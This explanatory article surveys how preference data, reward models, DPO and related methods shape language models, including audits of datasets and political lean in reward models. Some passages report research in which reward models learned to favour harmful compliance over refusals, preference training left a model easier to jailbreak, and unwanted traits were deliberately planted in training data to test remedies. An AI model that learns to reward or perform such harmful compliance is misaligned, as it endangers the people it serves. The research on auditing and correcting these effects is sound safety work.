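# How the content of preference and reward data shapes what language models learn

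## How preference data trains a language model

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a rater, human or machine, judged better. Developers use these records to change how a language model answers after it has learned to produce text. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across very large collections of text, which teaches it to continue documents rather than answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an untuned Llama model that received the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied the right name but continued with unrelated fragments of web-page text. A tuned model, Tülu 3, gave the name and the dates of office and then stopped.

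Developers call the tuning that makes this difference post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training follows, and many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training became famous with ChatGPT as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert now counts it as one of several components of post-training. Preference training mostly determines things that no program can check, such as tone, caution and the choice among acceptable answers. The model can learn any trait that consistently distinguishes the preferred answers from the others, including a political leaning or a hostile manner that nobody intended to teach.

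### From a rater's choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), reproduces a pair of answers from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on answers from many language models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A training record of this comparison contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. Because the answers differ in accuracy, length and caution, the record doesn't show which of these differences led the rater to choose GPT-4's.

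*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data at scale to train InstructGPT, a model whose training methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI selected about 40 contractors with a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time, so more than a quarter of the recorded preferences depended on which contractor ranked the answers.

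To turn choices into something a model can maximise, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The formula can also be inverted to calculate the reward gap from a vote. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding ten points to every reward would not change any of the probabilities, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards.

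The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced: where the original produced a prediction of the next token, the new layer produces a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Liu and colleagues note that, for the last layer, minimizing this loss amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Features that chosen answers consistently have more of gain weight, which is how the content of the data enters the score.

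With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41. Few datasets collect a hundred votes on one pair, however. In the widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset from the AI company Anthropic, each of 170,000 dialogues ends in two answers with a single label. Training on a single label widens the gap without limit unless similar pairs have the opposite label, so the reward model has to estimate the 60/40 split from the labels on similar pairs. This works moderately well. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on new comparisons, the models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as those contractors agreed with one another, and the choices of contractors left out of the training 69.6% of the time.

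### From a score to a changed model

The language model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. No human rater takes part in this stage, and the reward model may fail on new answers that are unlike its training data.

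Partly for that reason, developers penalise the policy for straying from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. Beta sets the weight of this penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

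This objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. Fix one prompt, treat the probability of each answer as a free number, and require the numbers to sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for π(y) gives

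π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a number that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The best policy is the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of reward over beta.

If the vote is 60/40 for A and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy favours A by 1.5^(1/β) to 1. At a β of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which matches the vote. At a β of 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, and the policy answers A 98.3% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same relation in a slightly different form and gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal policy would answer A when the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

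| Raters preferring A | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A language model trained to maximise reward without a KL penalty learns to always give the response that the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that the distortion does not require a faulty reward model, since the reward model in the example represents the 51/49 split perfectly.

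Whether this is a defect depends on why the raters disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of all people believe some misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time. Slocum and colleagues grant that favouring the majority can filter out careless labels, as voting does. But they also give an example where it is a drawback: if raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the model can develop a habit of using that word. The formula is the same in every case, even when the forty are a group with a settled view of their own.

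The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model is 10 times as likely to give B as A, the 60/40 vote for A leaves the trained model 6.7 times as likely to give B at a beta of 1, but 5.8 times as likely to give A at a beta of 0.1. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

All these figures describe the point that training pushes towards, and real training may stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues mention early stopping as a practical remedy that OpenAI appears to have used, but they consider it incomplete because the target is still skewed.

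### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, leaves out the separate reward model. It rests on running the formula for the optimum in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

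−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly when the policy still has the pair in the wrong order. With the 60/40 vote, training converges when the expression inside σ equals 0.41. At that point, 60 pairs pull towards A with a weight of 0.4 each and 40 pull towards B with a weight of 0.6 each, so the two sides balance at 24. At a beta of 0.1, the default in the original paper, this again gives the policy that favours A by 58 to 1.

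DPO and RL therefore have the same target, at least where the Bradley–Terry model holds, but they train on different text. In its standard form, DPO uses a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while RL uses the policy's own. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that, as a result, the reward implied by DPO is poorly calibrated for answers the reference model would almost never produce. Some variants are meant to avoid this. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares with PPO and DPO, drops the reference model, scores answers by their average log probability per token, and requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin.

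In practice, DPO and PPO can perform similarly. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summarizing forum posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, and the PPO model's 57% of the time. Their models had at most six billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large systems. Liu and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the amount of data and on how well the model can represent the preferences in it.

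### Imitating only the preferred answers

SFT trains on example answers without comparing them. Its loss is −log π(answer), summed over the examples, and it falls as the model makes those answers more probable. According to Lambert, SFT gives the model specific text to reproduce token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

If a developer fine-tunes only on the chosen answers from the 60/40 vote, the training set contains 60 copies of A and 40 of B, and the best imitation gives A 60% of the time. The loss does not include beta, and nothing amplifies the majority. Plain SFT also has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its loss is largest on answers that were improbable before training, so examples with unfamiliar content can change a model a lot. SFT can also be a weak way to improve answers. Rafailov and colleagues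 fine-tuned on chosen summaries alone and found no significant improvement over the model they started from.

Rejection fine-tuning lies between imitation and RL. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model or a person selects the best, and the model trains on the selected answers with the ordinary SFT loss. The method discards the rejected answers, so the model never trains against them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes several such methods, including RAFT and ReST, as "SFT-like".

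Repeating this procedure amplifies a small preference. Suppose a model gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half, and writes two answers at a time. A quarter of the pairs are both A, a quarter are both B, and half are mixed. If raters pick A in 60% of the mixed pairs, A makes up 55% of the selected answers, and the next model produces it 55% of the time. After ten rounds, the model produces A about 89% of the time. If A always scored higher and the selector always took the higher-scoring answer, A would reach 75% after one round.

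Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case, with image generators in mind, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. When each selection is from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of retraining produce the same distribution as RL with a beta of 1/t. Ten rounds therefore match a beta of 0.1 and again produce the 58 to 1 preference, although no step involves a penalty or a rejected answer.

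### Data, reward model and policy

Researchers can study what a preference dataset favours, what a reward model learns from it, or what the policy does as a result. A finding on one of these does not settle the others. Researchers can establish what a dataset favours before any training by comparing the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

Preference pairs do not fully determine what a reward model learns. In the South African example, scoring answers by accuracy, length or caution would put GPT-4's answer first, and the loss on that pair cannot distinguish among these criteria. Only other pairs can, if the dataset contains short correct answers and long wrong ones. DPO has no separate reward model to examine, but a researcher can still compute the implied reward from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to an answer.

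The policy's behaviour also depends on beta, the reference model and the training method. The same 60/40 vote gave 60% under imitation and 98.3% under DPO at a beta of 0.1. So a small bias in a reward model can produce a small or a large bias in behaviour. If one party's slogan scores 0.1 higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.1 at a beta of 1, and by about 22,000 at a beta of 0.01.

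## Finding out what a preference dataset rewards

A preference dataset rarely comes with an explanation of what its raters wanted. Researchers can test whether raters favour long answers, for example, by comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, but such tests find only patterns that somebody thought to look for. A reward model can pick up patterns that nobody suspected, but its scores do not show what they are. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds such patterns without a prior list and describes them in words.

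A preference dataset's measurable preferences are the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ, and its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer the raters chose. If both answers to every prompt are secular, the dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and religious answers, however many people vote. If some pairs do differ in this way, raters may favour secular answers, religious answers or neither.

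### From answer pairs to readable features

The first step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting the embedding of answer B from that of answer A gives a list that represents how the answers differ, but the individual numbers have no clear meaning. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few components. It approximates each difference as

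e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

The 32 directions d, called features, are the same for every pair in the dataset, but the weights z vary by pair. On average, only four of a pair's 32 weights are nonzero. This limit pushes the network to learn differences that recur across many pairs, such as one answer refusing a request that the other fulfils. This step doesn't use the raters' choices, so developers can run it before they pay anyone to vote.

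In the second step, GPT-5 puts each feature into words. It reads five pairs with large weights on the feature and writes a phrase describing how the answers differ. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the phrase better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate with its weights more than chance would explain. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, only a quarter as many features passed.

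The third step relates each feature to the votes with a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the pair's weight on the feature, rescaled to a standard deviation of one, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from appearing to help merely because longer answers tend to win. With a β of 0.41, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature would multiply the odds of winning by 1.5, raising a 50% chance to 60%. The researchers also convert each result into an average change in the predicted chance of winning, the measure used below.

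A regression on all the features at once is in effect a small reward model with readable inputs. Movva and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a full reward model, fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The regression's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.672, and the full model's averaged 0.766. The regression achieved 93% of the full model's advantage over guessing on votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models, but only 30% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF).

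### What seven datasets favour

Besides LMArena and HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues analysed PRISM, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference data mixture behind Tülu 3, and a Reddit dataset that treats upvotes as preferences. The seventh dataset was Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected from raters in five countries and describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Movva and colleagues first removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their results therefore concern style and content much more than accuracy.

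The table gives the features with the largest positive and negative effects in each dataset, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Most favoured | Most disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
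| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal reply (−34) |

Raters in most datasets preferred answers that addressed the question directly, but their other preferences often differed between datasets. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model check for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favoured an informal tone, which counted against an answer in PRISM more than any other feature. PRISM's organisers had encouraged raters to raise contentious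 topics. These raters disliked answers that asserted definite opinions (−8), but less than they disliked answers that declined to take any position (−14).

Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets. A standard reward model cannot represent disagreement between two populations, so opposite preferences may cancel out or combine in ways that are hard to predict.

### Votes against refusals

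On LMArena, three of the five features with the largest effects were potentially unsafe. The dislike of refusals had the largest effect. The researchers read the pairs with the highest weights on this feature and found that users overwhelmingly preferred answers that often complied with toxic requests to answers that correctly refused them. Answers that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points. That effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so the dislike of refusals alone doesn't explain it.

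LMArena voters write their own prompts, so whoever judges a refusal is usually the person who was refused. Raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF penalised harmful compliance, but in the Tülu 3 mixture, answers that violated content guidelines by fulfilling a request had an estimated advantage of 10 points.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether correcting a few labels would change what a reward model learns. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest weights on the refusal feature and swapped the labels, so the refusal became the chosen answer. The votes came from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so the swaps affected only a small part of the data. They trained a reward model on each version of the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%.

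With the original labels, the reward model picked the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions. This is far worse than guessing, so the model had learned to score unsafe answers above safe ones. With 1,000 labels swapped, it got 46.2% right. The paper's abstract gives this gain as "+37%", meaning percentage points. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

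This is good evidence that a small, identifiable set of votes caused much of the problem. But the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it.

Developers also use LMArena votes to rank models. Swapping the same 1,000 labels changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

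A newer study extends this kind of audit to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for features that separate its chosen answers from its rejected ones, and found that preference training on Dolci left a model easier to jailbreak (to talk out of its safeguards) than SFT alone had. They also tested remedies other than changing labels. One subtracts a feature's score s from the reward:

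r′ = r − λs

where λ sets the size of the correction. Another, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, which developers remove after training.

To test the remedies, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the prompts used for SFT and DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. Both remedies substantially reduced how often the DPO-trained model showed the traits. Deleting the individual words that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread across the whole answer.

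### Common preferences and written principles

Other researchers have directly asked a language model why users preferred one response to another. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, took 18,319 votes from an earlier release of data from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. They showed GPT-4o each pair of responses and the user's choice, and asked for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the votes. Clarity appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

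These 21 categories contain over 89% of the 4,469 phrases that GPT-4o produced. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they capture over 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. Because the prompt asked for "stylistic" reasons, a category such as clarity was more likely to turn up than a wish to see a harmful request fulfilled.

In a check, 50 people picked GPT-4o's reason for a vote more than 70% of the time and "other reason" about 8% of the time, but they were explaining strangers' votes, not their own. The categories have some practical value. When Vodrahalli and colleagues used DPO to train two models on one category of votes at a time, the models improved significantly on nearly 40% of the preferences. Training on the conciseness votes shortened answers by 60%.

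Inverse constitutional AI produces written rules instead of categories. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues start from the judgements and search for principles that would reproduce them. A language model proposes principles for each pair of answers, such as preferring the more polite one. An algorithm groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers keep the principles that most often reproduce the original choices.

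The extracted principles are instructions, so the researchers could test them by giving them to a model and counting how many of the dataset's choices it reproduced. In one test, they reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a dataset of general human preferences, and extracted principles from 65 pairs. On new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them. The principles therefore carried information about the labels, though the model still failed to reproduce about a third of them.

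When applied to about 13,000 ordinary preferences, the method found some rules that favor undesirable traits. A rule to choose the "overly lengthy" answer agreed with 57.1% of the LMArena votes to which it applied and 57.7% of those in PRISM.

Movva and colleagues compared inverse constitutional AI with their own autoencoder method by taking the ten strongest features from each on five datasets. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from inverse constitutional AI. The principles also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers, but they did better than the autoencoder's features on PKU-SafeRLHF when the researchers entered both sets into the same regression. Inverse constitutional AI tends to find broad rules and the autoencoder narrower ones, so an auditor has reason to use both.

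### When the reward model resists the label

All these methods describe the votes. An earlier study, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), measured how often reward models agree with them. It tested two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained before the project added HH-RLHF to its data and one trained after. The first scored the human-preferred answer higher in 57% of the 160,800 pairs, and the second did so in 74%.

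The second model's preference therefore did not match the human label in the remaining 26% of pairs. The paper's abstract links this figure to the parts of the dataset where a language model's choice also differed from the humans', but the figure in the results section covers all 160,800 pairs. It consists of 18% that both models got wrong and 8% that only the second model got wrong. The second model was trained on these pairs, yet its 74% accuracy is about what Ouyang and colleagues' reward models achieved on new comparisons.

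Many of the resisted labels may be noisy. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it rated both answers equally in 73% of pairs. When it preferred one, its preference matched the human's on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. This doesn't prove that the human raters were wrong, since language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

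The later model still learned the dataset's general preference for harmless answers. Other things being equal, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 points higher afterwards. A reward model can learn what a dataset favours overall even when its scores contradict a quarter of the individual judgements.

### Predictive features and raters' reasons

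A feature can predict choices without being what the raters cared about. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging from the pairs, the raters were probably rejecting irrelevant answers rather than environmentalism. In one pair, the user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet.

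A reward model trained on these votes might nevertheless give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability where it is relevant. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the raters' choices. The correlation may therefore matter more than the raters' motives for predicting the effects of training, but it can be badly misleading as a guide to what raters want. Findeis and colleagues add that several sets of principles may fit the same votes equally well.

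Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, so the features can be partly checked against those explanations. In a sample of 5,000, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair being judged, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features clearly overlap with the raters' stated reasons, but about 40% of explanations mentioned no active feature.

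Asking people about their preferences can also improve the predictions. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed participants plain-language descriptions of the preferences a model had inferred from their choices, and let them edit the descriptions. In experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices, with about 450 people each, the edits made predictions of further choices more accurate. The participants evidently knew things about their preferences that the model had missed.

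Averages can also hide disagreement among raters. In Community Alignment, raters preferred lists to prose on average, with a mean coefficient for prose of −0.37, but the standard deviation across raters was 0.42. From this spread, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred prose. The variation partly follows age, gender and education.

### Preferences that no pair can reveal

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about values, but they generated the answers differently. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, and its answer pairs differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, and the resulting pairs differ more in substance.

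They did so because models' answers varied less than people's preferences. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, people within every country disagreed widely over whether answers should lean traditional or secular, and whether they should stress security or self-expression. They put the same everyday prompts to 21 language models in English, and the models' answers leaned almost uniformly towards secularism and self-expression. Among sets of four answers drawn independently from one model, on average only 15% contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one that stressed security. Asking for diverse values in a single prompt raised these shares to 60% and 53%.

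The missing answers limited what training could achieve. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards each of the four values with prompting, SFT, DPO and a form of RL. All four methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers and substantially better with the more varied ones. Recruiting more raters would not have solved the problem, because a rater who wants a traditional answer cannot choose one that isn't offered. The same limit applies to political stances, because many common datasets have a small value gap between chosen and rejected answers, which means the two take similar positions on contested questions.

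## Political and social leanings inside reward models

A preference dataset with a small value gap can still produce a reward model that scores one political side higher. A reward model starts out as a language model, and pretraining has already taught it which words, topics and opinions tend to occur together. In simplified form, the score of an answer y is

r(y) = w · h(y)

where h(y) is the list of features (internal numbers) that the language model computes from the text, and w holds the weights of the new last layer. For a left-leaning statement L and a right-leaning statement R, the gap in score is

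r(L) − r(R) = w · (h(L) − h(R))

Suppose a reward model is trained only to score true statements about science above false ones. Training raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the true statements, such as a textbook-like tone. If that weight is 0.5, and left-leaning statements about energy average 0.6 on the feature while right-leaning ones average 0.2, the feature makes the left-leaning statements score 0.2 points higher on average, even if no training pair mentions energy policy. Real training also changes the features, but a political lean can arise in the same way.

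Language models have internal features that track political party. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress with an area under the ROC curve of 0.935. If a reward model's weights overlap with a direction that tracks party, even by accident, one party's statements gain an advantage in its scoring.

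### Scoring matched political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) measured this advantage directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate TwinViews-13k, a dataset of 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports a legal mandate for paid family leave, and the right-leaning one supports letting employers decide.

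Three open reward models trained on general preference data, from the projects RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM, all gave left-leaning statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones. The lean was larger in the larger models, but the three also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

General preference data reward many things at once, including helpfulness, politeness and caution. To narrow this down, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, none of which had any earlier preference training. They used four datasets:

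- TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions
- FEVER, which contains claims about people and things described in Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study

The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset five times, on different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements received higher average scores, and the lean usually grew with model size. The 12 results are not independent, because every model came from the same family and was tested on the same statements. The comparison of sizes is better controlled than the one among the open reward models, but the training method also differed, since the researchers trained all the parameters of the smallest model and only small added components in the two larger ones.

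### Differences between topics

The lean varied widely by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression with an overall effect of political side and an adjustment for each topic. The paper's table lists the adjustments, so the gap on a topic is the overall effect plus that topic's adjustment. For taxation in the open reward models, for example, the overall effect (−0.516) and the adjustment (+0.641) add up to +0.125. The table below gives these sums for nine of the 15 topics. A negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher.

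| Topic | Open reward models | Pythia models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Taxation is the only topic on which right-leaning statements scored higher in both groups of models. For the open reward models, the gap is small compared with the standard errors of the two scores (0.14 and 0.18), so these models may have no lean on taxation. The sizes of the values in the two columns are not comparable, because each reward model has its own scale.

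Even gaps as small as those in the second column can matter in training. At a beta of 0.1, the gap of 0.23 on labour unions would multiply the odds in favour of the left-leaning statement by about 10.

The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that reward models lean left because left-leaning statements are more often true. Scientific evidence bears more directly on climate change than on most of the other topics, yet the models trained on facts leaned only slightly left on climate change and most strongly on labour unions. Many TwinViews statements are also about what governments or employers should do, which facts alone can't settle.

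### Political content and style

Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that the truthfulness datasets contained political content. They searched the data for political keywords and read every match. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset had some political content. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples about the environment, including a question whose correct answer is that human actions caused recent warming. They removed all the political examples they found before training the models, so the results above do not depend on them. A keyword search can miss indirect references, but a second check with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples per dataset also found very little.

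The second explanation was style. False statements in these datasets often have recognisable wording. Several of the published FEVER samples, for example, contain the phrases "has only ever been" or "is incapable of". If right-leaning statements used more negative or restrictive words, a reward model could score them lower because they sounded like falsehoods. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model on each dataset that counts only single words and two- or three-word sequences. If wording caused the lean, the simple model should have shown it too.

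It did so on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style is a likely cause there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the Pythia models. Simple differences in wording are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lean, but a count of short phrases doesn't measure tone or how an argument is structured.

Differences in style could more easily affect the results on the test statements. The researchers report that they told GPT-3.5 to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in the paper's appendix contains no such instruction. In the published samples, the left-leaning statement on clean energy is about new jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one is about distorted markets and wasted taxes. A reward model that scores positive language higher would give the left-leaning statement the better score regardless of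 the statement's politics.

The right-leaning statements were also harder to identify. A small Gemma model gave left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but gave right-leaning statements an average probability of only 65% of being conservative. Fulay and colleagues found that a few right-leaning statements expressed a conservative idea, such as school choice, in language more typical of the left.

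### Comparing scores with survey answers

TwinViews shows which of two statements a reward model scores higher, but not whose views the model resembles. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers of real people. Most of the comparison used OpinionQA, which contains 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and answers from 60 demographic groups.

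The method gives the reward model a question together with each possible answer and records the scores. A softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose a group's answers were 40%, 40% and 20%. Elle measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, calculated as the probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Here the distance is 0.375. Dividing it by the largest possible distance, 2, and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match.

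On average, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with family incomes under $30,000 and those who named a party other than the main options also ranked well. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked worst. The order was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Within categories, the correlation was 0.91 for income and 0.83 for political party, but only 0.05 for US citizenship.

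These rankings do not show a preference for the left, and they may partly reflect how alignment is measured. In the example above, a reward model that gave all three answers the same score would have an alignment of 0.90, higher than the model that ranked them. Groups whose members disagree are therefore easier to match than groups with a settled view, even for a model that favors no answer. This could help explain why people with extreme views ranked so low.

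The measure also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score makes the shares more extreme without changing the ranking of the answers. Overall alignment varied mainly by model. On PRISM, alignment ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver model to 0.93 for a Pythia model from OpenAssistant. Elle used a different distance for PRISM because its answers have no natural order.

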